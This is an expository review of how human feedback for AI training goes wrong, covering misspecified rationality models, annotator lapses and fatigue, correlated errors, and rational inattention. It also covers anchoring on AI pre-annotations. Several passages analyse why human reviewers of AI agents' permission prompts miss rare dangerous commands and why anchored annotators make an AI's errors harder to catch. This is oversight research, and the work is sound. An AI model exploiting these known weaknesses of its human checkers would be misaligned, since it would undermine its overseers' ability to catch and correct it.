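Skalse and Abate also prove that the Boltzmann model, like any other in which behavior changes continuously with preferences, can't guarantee a good answer if the observed behavior differs even slightly from what the model predicts. The theorem assumes that the possible reward functions include all those of some fixed size. One reason for the result is that someone who slightly prefers A behaves almost identically to someone who slightly prefers B, although their preferences are opposite. Confusing the two may do little harm, since neither person cares greatly, but Skalse and Abate's measure ignores how much is at stake.

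Skalse and Abate's results conflict with those of Hong and colleagues less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues' guarantee requires a single best-fitting set of preferences, but in the room example many sets fit equally well, and Skalse and Abate argue that this is usually the case. The two groups also measure error differently. When the AI assumes a β of 1 and the true value is 0.85, Hong and colleagues count an error of 0.15, while Skalse and Abate count none because the ranking of policies stays the same. A slightly wrong model of the human is therefore fairly safe when the AI has to find one landing site, but much less safe when people's values could take almost any form.

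### What annotators believe about the AI

An AI's model of a person can also be wrong about her beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines what annotators believe about the ability of the AI they are helping to train. These beliefs matter when annotators compare short clips, because they have to imagine what the AI will do next.

Suppose an annotator compares two clips of a delivery robot, one where it sets off along a canal path and one where it takes a longer route. Arriving by the canal path is worth 10, arriving by the longer route 6, and falling in −100. The canal path is better only if the chance of falling in is below about 3.6%. An annotator who assumes the robot steers perfectly will prefer the canal path, and may teach a clumsy robot to use it.

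The study finds that annotators are often better off not assuming that the agent is optimal. In the canal example, the assumption is harmless if the robot is very unlikely to fall in.

The study also included an experiment with people, which found that their beliefs about an agent's abilities affect the preferences they give. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary annotators assume perfection.

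### An optimistic assumption inside the learner

An AI that learns by assuming people choose well has an idealized model of humans built into it. Its inferences can be accurate if the assumption is true, and they may be no worse if it is false, as with a wrong β, but they can also be much worse. A forecast of the AI's accuracy that relies on the same assumption is therefore optimistic.

More data of the same kind won't correct the error. By the novelist's own values, writing is better than television by 3. If she writes on 5 evenings out of 30, an AI that assumes a β of 1 infers that she prefers television by 1.6, give or take about 1. After 300 evenings in the same proportion, it still infers 1.6, give or take 0.3.

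## Inattention and fatigue: when errors average out and when they do not

Watching the novelist for 300 evenings doesn't help because she makes the same mistake every night. If her mistakes were random, more data would help a great deal. Developers who train AI on human feedback usually count on errors averaging out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this among the assumptions built into RLHF, describing it as the idea that combining annotators' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. Whether errors from inattention and fatigue average out depends on which questions an annotator slips on and what she does when she isn't paying attention. This is so even though they look like the easiest cases for the assumption, since a tired annotator seems as likely to slip one way as the other.

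### Random lapses

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time when she reads them, but one time in five she doesn't read them and picks at random. She then picks A in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns 90% into a score gap of 2.20 and 82% into a gap of 1.52, so the reward model underestimates how much better A is but still ranks it first. In general, if she would pick A with probability P when attentive and lapses at a rate ℓ, she picks it with probability

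$$(1-\ell)\,P+\frac{\ell}{2}$$

which is above one half whenever P is, unless she never pays attention at all.

Lapses distort strong preferences more than weak ones. If she prefers A to B 99% of the time when attentive, the same lapse rate shrinks the gap by more than half, from 4.60 to 2.11. This can matter when a choice involves risk. Suppose she also prefers B to C 90% of the time, and an AI that has learned only from these two comparisons must choose between B for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. The gamble is better by her true preferences, because its expected gain over B is 0.4 × 4.60 = 1.84 and its expected loss is 0.6 × 2.20 = 1.32. By the learned scores, the expected gain is 0.84 and the expected loss is 0.91, so the AI chooses B.

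If the lapse rate is known, an AI can correct for it. It can subtract the 10 percentage points that come from guessing, then divide by 0.8, which turns 82% back into 90%. The 2017 experiment with short video clips used this kind of correction.

Using several annotators also helps. If five people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost never wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. He also showed that adding people makes the majority less accurate when each person is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 45% of the time, a majority of five is right 41% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 16%.

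### What breaks the benign case

A default answer can make a reviewer wrong more than half the time on yes-or-no questions, which random guessing can't do. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90% of dangerous commands when she reads them, but half the time she clicks "approve" without reading. She then rejects only 45% of dangerous commands overall, and a panel of 101 reviewers like her, deciding by majority vote, would let most of them through.

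A different voting rule would fix this problem. If one rejection out of five is enough to block a command, the panel stops 95% of the dangerous ones. It also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of safe commands, the panel blocks nearly 10% of them. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used both rules. They asked crowdworkers whether a text was consistent with its source, and counted it as inconsistent either if a majority said so or if any one worker did.

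Lapses that favor neither answer can also distort the reward model if they are more common in some comparisons than in others. Suppose annotators compare a long answer and a short answer with the same reference answer. When they read carefully, they prefer the long answer to the reference 90% of the time and the short one 80% of the time. But the long answer is tedious, so in half of its comparisons they give up and guess at random, which lowers its win rate to 70%. The reward model then puts the long answer 0.85 above the reference and the short one 1.39 above it, reversing their true order. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct this.

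A third problem arises when people make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose five raters are each right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions, but only 10% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those answers contain a persuasive error. Each rater is right 70% of the time overall, but their majority is right only about 75% of the time, compared with 84% if their errors were independent. Adding more raters hardly raises the 75%. Showing all the raters the same AI suggestion could have the same effect.

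Shared mistakes are hard to notice because they raise agreement between raters. Two raters who each have an independent 70% chance of being right on every question agree on 58% of them, while the two who share their blind spots agree on 82%. A developer who chose the pair that agreed more often would be choosing the pair whose errors don't average out.

### Attention as a cost

Economists have a theory of which mistakes people make when they can't attend to everything. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that carries only so many bits per second. A rationally inattentive person knows that her attention is limited and directs it where it is most useful.

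*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) works out what this implies for a choice between a few options. The person starts with beliefs about how good each option might be. She can investigate anything in any detail, but every reduction in her uncertainty, measured by entropy, takes effort. It is as if she were asking yes-or-no questions, each requiring the same effort. She then picks whichever option looks best. She never spends effort distinguishing between findings that would lead her to the same decision.

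With β equal to one divided by the price of information, the chance that she picks option c is

$$P(c)=\frac{p(c)\,e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'}p(c')\,e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula with a weight, p(c), added for each option. The weight is how often she picks that option across all the cases she handles, and it reflects what she expected before looking.

Consider a reviewer with β = 1 who approves 95% of the commands she sees. One of them has a fault that makes rejecting it better by 2 units. Under the plain Boltzmann formula she would reject it 88% of the time. With the weights, the chance is

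$$\frac{0.05\,e^{2}}{0.05\,e^{2}+0.95}\approx 28\%$$

Five such reviewers who investigate independently would reject the command by majority only 14% of the time.

The 95% can't be chosen freely, because it must equal her average approval rate across all commands. If rejecting a faulty command and approving a sound one are each better by 2 than the alternative, she approves 95% overall when 15.7% of commands are faulty. The same condition determines her behavior at other fault rates.

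| Commands that are faulty | Commands she rejects | Faulty commands she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 30% | 24% | 70% |
| 20% | 11% | 47% |
| 15.7% | 5% | 28% |
| Under 11.9% | 0% | 0% |

As faults become rarer, she misses a larger share of them. When the fault rate is below about 12%, checking takes more effort than it is worth to her, so she approves everything unread. *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), uses the same logic to explain why people and governments prepare too little for rare events such as financial crises and pandemics.

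Higher stakes have the opposite effect, because doubling every payoff is equivalent to halving the effort needed to get information. If 5% of commands are faulty, the reviewer in the table rejects none of them. If the right decision were worth 4 units to her instead of 2, she would reject 65% of the faulty ones. But the stakes have to be her own. A paid reviewer may lose nothing when a command destroys someone else's data, and she still has to make the effort of reading it.

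This inattention also misleads an AI that learns from her decisions. If the AI fits the plain formula to a rejection rate of 28%, it infers that approving the faulty command is better by 0.94, when rejecting it is better by 2. This error is easier to repair than most, because the overall approval rate is in the data. The weights shift the apparent gap toward approval by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and adding that back gives the right answer. The AI must still assume that she approves so often because she expects commands to be fine, since a reviewer who paid full attention to the faults but had a standing preference of 2.94 for approving would behave exactly the same way.

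Matějka and McKay prove that the weights drop out, leaving the plain Boltzmann formula, if the person cannot tell the options apart before she investigates. Two AI answers shown in random order roughly meet this condition, because an annotator has no reason to favor the left one or the right one. The condition fails if one answer is visibly longer and she has learned that long answers tend to be better, and it fails badly for a reviewer who has just approved fifty harmless commands. The Boltzmann formula may therefore be a fairly good description of annotators who compare answers, but it is an optimistic assumption for reviewers who look for rare faults.

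Matějka and McKay acknowledge that these results depend on how they measure the cost of information. The theory also assumes that the reviewer knows how common faults are and divides her attention optimally. Both assumptions are demanding for someone who is too busy to read.

### Rare targets

Psychologists have found the same pattern in people searching pictures. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

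In later experiments with simulated baggage scans, Wolfe's group found that people became less willing to report a target, without becoming much worse at telling targets from clutter. As a result, misses rose and false alarms fell. The weights in Matějka and McKay's formula have a similar effect.

Some of the misses may have been slips of the finger by people used to answering "no". Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But in 2009, Wolfe's group found that with more realistic baggage images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Professionals also miss rare targets more often. In a 2013 study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 30% of cancers in test cases hidden among their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, compared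 with 12% when half of the cases showed cancer.

Rational inattention correctly predicts that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but it exaggerates the effect. If misses and false alarms matter equally, a rationally inattentive person who misses 7% of targets when targets appear in half the pictures should stop looking once they appear in fewer than 7%. At 1% she would miss all of them, whereas Wolfe's participants still found 70%. Perhaps they cared more about misses than about false alarms, or kept looking because someone had asked them to.

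This could also explain why testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study were less likely to block a dangerous command late in a session. They might have been tired by then, but they had also seen fifty or more commands that gave them no reason to worry. Rest would help with tiredness but not with a low expectation of danger. Airports counter low expectations by inserting images of fictitious weapons into baggage scans, so that screeners see threats more often. In the example above, planting enough faulty commands to raise their share from 5% to 20% would raise the reviewer's rejection rate for faulty commands from zero to 47%, as long as she cared about catching the planted ones.

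### What happens to annotators over time

There is less direct evidence about the people who label data for AI. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) designs a system that accounts for fatigue when it assigns work. No suitable data on the size of the effect existed, so the paper assumes a 2% loss of performance at each step, with the first step after 50 labels.

In one of the more detailed records, the Setswana study by Abdulmumin and colleagues, three students labeled tweets over about ten weeks. Agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64. Hurrying doesn't seem to be the reason. The students' typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9, but the largest speed-up came early, while agreement was still high. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on the others. They lapsed only slightly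 more on long tweets, where agreement was 0.73, compared with 0.77 on the shortest.

The runs of identical labels are weaker evidence that students were labeling on autopilot than they seem. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Positive, negative and neutral labels placed in random order, in the proportions of the final dataset, would produce an average run of about 1.6. A modest change in the mix of tweets, or in how readily a student called one neutral, could account for much of the rise.

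Timing made the largest difference. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labeled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who work at the same time have similar energy levels and similar views of borderline cases. They also note that the fifth batch coincided with end-of-term tests and the last with exam preparation, which may have spread the work over more days. Students who labeled a tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting in the same room. If they talked, they would have agreed more without necessarily being more accurate, and the study has no independent record of the right answers.

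Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide better evidence about which texts people disagree on. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. They labeled the texts themselves and had 13 language models label them using the same written instructions. They then gave 165 crowdworkers 20 texts each, half from those the models agreed on most and half from those the models agreed on least.

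The crowdworkers disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided the models and on those that divided the three researchers. So disagreement depends heavily on the text, contrary to the simplest lapse model. Much of it may not be carelessness. Vague instructions can also cause it, and a majority vote can't settle a question that the instructions leave open. When the researchers rewrote one vague set of instructions, their own agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance.

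Nakamura and colleagues limited each crowdworker to 20 texts to reduce fatigue, but the crowdworkers still agreed with the researchers less than recent language models did. Fatigue from a long session can't explain that, but inattention from the start or a lack of training could. Because of the limit, the study doesn't show what happens after 200 texts.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (late 2026) timed its annotators to check for fatigue and found no sign of it. Each annotator read 60 pairs of stories, about 1,000 words per pair, and rated them on six dimensions. Their pace stayed steady throughout. This is only weak evidence that their judgement held up, because speed and agreement did not change together in the Setswana study.

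### Order effects

An annotator's answer can also depend on what she has just seen. In 2017, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found clear evidence of this in three crowdsourced datasets. After giving one label, an annotator may be more or less likely to give it again, and a bad item can raise or lower the score of the next one.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, noticed that she had become more sensitive to objectivity and was giving the next texts lower scores than she otherwise might have. The researchers had shuffled the texts separately for each annotator, and they suspect that the different orders explain some of the disagreement between annotators.

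Shuffling the texts separately for each annotator lowers agreement but makes the average more accurate. If everyone reads them in the same order, all the annotators mark down the same text because it follows a run of subjective ones. With different orders, the effect falls on different texts and mostly averages out. The same is true of fatigue, since shuffling spreads the tired answers over the whole dataset instead of leaving them all on the last texts. Shuffling can't help with lapses caused by the text itself, such as a long answer that is tedious wherever it appears.

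### How many labels are wrong

Nahum and colleagues measured how many errors remain in finished datasets. They took 160 examples from each of four widely used datasets with yes-or-no labels for factual consistency. Where a group of language models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers rechecked the example. They found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers didn't recheck labels that the models agreed with, and people and models may share some mistakes.

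Nahum and colleagues name fatigue, inattention, subjective tasks and poor guidelines as possible causes of the errors, but they didn't try to separate them. The distinction matters for training because random errors at a rate of 21% mainly weaken the signal, while a model can learn errors that cluster on one kind of example as if they were correct.

### When raters share the same strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose how fatigue and stress could push many annotators in the same direction. Many work for the same few contractors, with similar hours, pay and exposure to disturbing material. If strain changes what they like in an answer, it might do so similarly for all of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that annotators under sustained strain come to favor answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

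Strain on annotators can shift the average of their labels as well as add noise, and adding more annotators averages out only the noise. Suppose a fifth of all labels come from annotators under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the validating answer. Overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. This shift remains however many annotators there are, even if they all work independently. In a reward model it becomes a score advantage of about 0.12, which is small, but training that optimizes hard for the score can magnify it.

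The other effect is a loss of precision. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent people:

$$\frac{1000}{1+(200-1)\times 0.1}\approx 48$$

A developer with 1,000 annotators might therefore be far too confident in an average that is also wrong. Both calculations use invented numbers. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, and most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who do a different job.

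The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no results. Its most direct prediction is that the more distressing content annotators have seen, the more they prefer validating answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it would count against the hypothesis if labels stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, instructions and AI models. Their proposed pilot study would only check whether the validating style can be measured reliably, by giving 200 prompts to three versions of one openly available language model. It couldn't show that strain caused the style. That would take a controlled experiment or records of what each annotator saw and when, and AI companies and their contractors rarely publish such records.

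## Anchoring: when people lean on what the AI suggests

Annotators with different employers, hours and moods can still make the same mistake if they all see the same suggestion. To save time, developers often use pre-annotation, in which an AI labels the data first and paid workers then correct it. The workers are supposed to catch the AI's errors, but they see its answer while they judge each item.

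*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an anchoring experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose number was 10 and 45% among people whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

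Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring. They thought people start from the number they have and adjust it too little. The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished calculation. When students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, their median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512, presumably because the first few steps give a smaller product. The right answer is 40,320.

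### Which anchors work

Unlike many famous results in psychology, anchoring replicates well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested four anchoring questions, including the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest, on 36 groups of people in several countries. The anchors shifted estimates on every question in every group. The effects ranged from about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original study. But *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* points out that the shifts themselves were smaller than in the original. Because the effects are measured in standard deviations, a smaller spread of answers can make a smaller shift look larger. The two studies also calculated their effects differently.

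Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of about 0.83 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who sees a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80% of people who see a low one. The effect remained large after they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. It was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, measured something other than what people were estimating, or happened to be nearby.

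The last kind has replicated poorly. An experiment published in 2008 suggested that people expect to pay more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, ran three similar studies and found no such effect, though ordinary anchors worked well on the same sort of question. They conclude that people have to think about a number explicitly before it can anchor them. The replication database FORRT, in *Incidental environmental anchors*, lists a second failed replication, with an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original. Results are also mixed for arbitrary anchors in studies of what people will pay.

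An AI's suggestion has none of these weaknesses, because the annotator has to think about it, it answers her question, and she has some reason to believe it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchors have more influence when they carry more information about the answer and when people have other things on their minds, and less influence on people who feel they know the subject. A busy annotator with little expertise and a generally reliable AI is therefore likely to lean on it heavily. Nearly all of this research concerns numbers, though, and annotators mostly choose labels or compare texts.

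### When leaning on the AI helps

Leaning on a suggestion can be sensible. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* argues that anchors made people's estimates worse in these experiments because the experimenters chose misleading ones. For example, Everest is about 29,000 feet high, and few people would expect to be asked whether it is higher than 2,000. Anchors closer to the truth would presumably have improved the estimates.

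A simple model shows when a suggestion helps. Suppose a person's final judgment J is a weighted average of her own estimate X and the anchor A:

$$J=(1-w)\,X+w\,A$$

If w is 0, she ignores the anchor, and if w is 1, she copies it. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, anchors 55 points apart produced estimates 20 points apart, which gives a w of about 0.36.

Now suppose an annotator estimates people's ages from photographs. Her own estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 years, so her mean squared error is 100. An AI's estimates are also right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 years, and its errors are independent of hers. If she sees the AI's estimate first and w is 0.6, her mean squared error falls to

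$$0.4^2\times 10^2+0.6^2\times 5^2=16+9=25$$

But suppose the AI also adds 20 years to the age of anyone with gray hair. For those people, her judgments are now 0.6 × 20 = 12 years too high on average. This raises her mean squared error by 144, to 169, so she would have done better without the AI. With these numbers, the suggestion helps her as long as the AI's constant error is less than about 14 years.

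An ideal annotator who knew how accurate the AI was would rely on it even more. She would set w at 0.8 and reduce her mean squared error to 20. If she also knew about the gray hair, she would subtract 20 years from the AI's estimate before using it. A real annotator errs by relying about equally on good and bad suggestions, because she can't tell them apart.

### The annotator as a check on the AI

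Anchoring makes the annotator a less independent check on the AI, whether the suggestion is good or bad. If X is the answer she would have given alone, A is the AI's suggestion, and w is the weight she gives that suggestion, her final answer differs from the AI's by (1 − w)(X − A). With a w of 0.6, every disagreement shrinks to 40% of its original size, so anyone who tests the AI against her answers will overestimate its accuracy.

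| Mean squared error | AI right on average | AI adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator without the AI's estimate | 100 | 100 |
| Annotator who sees it first | 25 | 169 |
| AI, compared with the true ages | 25 | 425 |
| AI, compared with an annotator who has not seen its estimate | 125 | 525 |
| AI, compared with an annotator who has | 20 | 84 |

Suppose a developer asks an expert to look at any photograph where the annotator's and the AI's estimates differ by more than 15 years. The expert sees 67% of the photographs in which the AI has added 20 years if the annotator works alone, but only 6% if the annotator sees the AI's estimate first.

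If the developer knew that w was 0.6, he could correct for this by lowering the threshold from 15 years to 6, which would catch the same photographs as before. In practice, w differs between people and questions. And if the annotator can only accept or reject the AI's answer, the developer has nothing to rescale, because her own estimate is never recorded.

An ideal annotator would not solve the problem either. If she gave the AI's suggestion a weight w of 0.8, her disagreements with it would shrink to a fifth of their original size. She would be right to use the suggestion if her job were to give the most accurate answer, but a developer who wants to test the AI needs the estimate she would have given without it.

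Adding annotators doesn't help either, since averaging removes their own errors but leaves the AI's. The average of ten annotators who work alone has a mean squared error of 10. If all ten first see the accurate AI's estimate, the error rises to 10.6, even though each annotator is much more accurate individually.

### Correcting an AI's figures

Anchoring is one cause of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. An annotator may also accept an AI's answer because rejecting it takes more work, or because she trusts machines in general. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) examined several such causes in a randomized experiment with 2,784 people.

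Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Every table came with a figure for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI," and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. Experts had already determined the right answers.

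The experiment varied three things. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. And half could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct. Participants judged about two thirds of these correctly, which is not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting everything.

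Participants who had to type in corrections made fewer of them. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. That difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. The extra typing was therefore harmful for someone who relies on reviewers to catch an AI's errors, but not for someone who only wants accurate labels. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them, so that finding a mistake doesn't create more work for the person who finds it.

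The bonus made no consistent difference. This is weak evidence that paying people can't make them more attentive, since a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75 is worth only 7.5 pence. The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help. But the result agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's, and with the metastudy, which found that incentives had little or no effect on anchoring.

Attitudes to AI, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week earlier, predicted performance best. People who liked AI and automation accepted more wrong figures. Skeptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Skepticism helped partly because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, skeptics might lose more accuracy by rejecting correct figures than they gain by catching extra errors,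 though they would still be better at finding the remaining errors.

Participants who hadn't taken the survey, and who are probably closer to a typical group of crowdworkers, performed much like the people who liked AI. Beck and colleagues add that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favorably, may overlook errors when they evaluate systems themselves.

The three early errors or successes had no lasting effect. This is evidence against one form of anchoring, in which people judge an AI by its first few answers and then keep that opinion. Earlier research had found that people rely on a system more if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck and colleagues' participants may already have had firm opinions about AI, or they may have judged each figure separately. An early error also can't reduce people's trust unless they notice it.

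The suggested figures themselves may still have influenced participants. Every participant saw a suggestion with every table, so the result can't be compared with how people respond without one.

Participants caught some kinds of errors much more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission. But they caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules, so a majority vote would catch even fewer. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct suggestion that also required specialist knowledge.

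### Labels that follow the suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared people who saw AI suggestions with people who didn't, collecting over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers. Most of the work used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each quote and chose from 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus." A label counted if at least three people chose it.

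Some annotators worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. Majorities chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without help and between 81% and 87% with its suggestions, depending on the format. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

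Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without help, although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident with help. Tversky and Kahneman similarly noted in 1974 that people are more confident when their sources of information agree, even if the sources agree only because they overlap. An annotator whose reading already relies on the AI's suggestion may treat the match between them as confirmation.

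Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the AI finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, so the increase came entirely from the difference in the human labels. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scored 0.44 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions.

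This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The task is subjective, and crowdworkers often disagreed with each other when they worked alone. The two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted crowd. They may have applied the definitions more consistently than people did, and annotators could have learned to use the labels properly from their suggestions. Or the models may share a different interpretation of the labels, which annotators then adopted. Schroeder and colleagues raise the second possibility for "Health Education & Support," where GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

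Without help, annotators found only four quotes in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data. With a list of GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19. A health department that used the assisted labels might spend more on publishing statistics, and it couldn't tell from those labels alone that the AI had changed the result.

### Less tiring work

Suggestions can also make the work easier. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), Islam and Goldwasser asked nine volunteers, mostly academics, to review GPT-4o's analysis of 150 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The analysis identified the moral value at stake in each tweet, such as fairness or loyalty, and who was helping or harming whom, along with explanations. The volunteers accepted the analysis or replaced it with their own.

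Most of Islam and Goldwasser's volunteers said the task would be hard or very hard without help, and all but one called it easy with GPT-4o's labels and explanations. They estimated that the explanations cut the time they needed by at least half and left them over 60% less exhausted, whereas Schroeder and colleagues timed their annotators. Islam and Goldwasser's volunteers could accept a whole analysis with one click, but most of Schroeder and colleagues' annotators had to read the suggestions and then select each label themselves.

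If the volunteers were less tired, they probably made fewer careless mistakes. Their agreement was almost perfect, at 0.979, even though most of them considered the task hard. But shared suggestions raise agreement whether or not they are right. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on pre-annotation in which errors were more systematic than those of people working alone. Suggestions may therefore lead people to make the same mistakes instead of different ones.

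Islam and Goldwasser report that GPT-4o was 90.79% accurate, but they counted an analysis as correct if most volunteers accepted it. When the volunteers didn't see GPT-4o's explanations, the figure fell to 64.81%. The explanations may have helped people recognize good answers, or they may have made bad answers more convincing. In Islam and Goldwasser's example of a bad answer, a tweet said only that the Pentagon would require vaccination for all troops by September 15. GPT-4o classified it as a moral statement about authority, with the explanation that the Pentagon was using its authority to protect the troops' health, although the tweet contained no such judgment.

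### Which way the assumption errs

When annotators have seen an AI's suggestions, an analysis that treats them as independent can underestimate or overestimate the accuracy of their labels. In the example with photographs, it would underestimate the accuracy of a single annotator who sees an accurate AI's estimates and overestimate the accuracy of one who sees the estimates that add 20 years. In both cases, it would overestimate how well humans check the AI, because the annotator disagrees with the AI less than she would have done alone. This makes the AI's errors harder to find and its test scores too high.

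Developers can measure anchoring by withholding suggestions on a random sample of items. They can also ask annotators to record their own answers before seeing the AI's. This gives annotators an anchor of their own, which may make them harder to persuade whether the AI is right or wrong. Both methods lose some of the time that suggestions are meant to save, although suggestions saved no time in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

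## When annotators have no settled preference

If an annotator records her answer before she sees the AI's, we learn what she would have said alone. We may not learn what she prefers, because she may have no preference until someone asks. In most anchoring experiments, the question has a right answer that people can stray from, such as the height of Everest. When someone rates a chatbot's reply, the only standard may be her own opinion, and people often answer questions they have no opinion about.

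### Opinions that change between interviews

American researchers interviewed the same voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse compared their answers over time. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he concluded that many people had no real view on some of the issues and picked an answer more or less at random. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, answers on some issues looked almost random over both two and four years. In 1970 Converse called such answers non-attitudes.

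Answers could also be unstable because the questions are vague, or because people have mixed feelings and answer from whichever consideration is on their minds that day. But Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know," so some people who give an opinion would rather not give one.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Other people answer consistently until someone asks the same thing in a different way. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. One student considered these two bets three times:

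| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36, for 1,600 points | 35 in 36, for 400 points |
| Chance of losing | 25 in 36, for 150 points | 1 in 36, for 100 points |
| Average value | 385 points | 386 points |
| Times he chose it | 0 | 3 |
| His bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

He always chose B over A but always bid more for A. Repeating either question would make him look perfectly reliable, yet his answers to the two questions rank A and B in opposite orders. If he acted on both, someone could sell him A for 550 points, swap it for B, and buy B back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer.

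Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute such reversals to a form of anchoring. People who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, but people choosing between two bets have no natural starting point. The two researchers later found the same pattern among Las Vegas casino patrons and reported it in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

People's judgments of chatbots can also depend on how they are asked. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and ranked the four. Participants ranked their highest-rated chatbot first only 69% of the time. Many of the mismatches may be near ties, because the chatbots' average ratings were within about ten points of each other.

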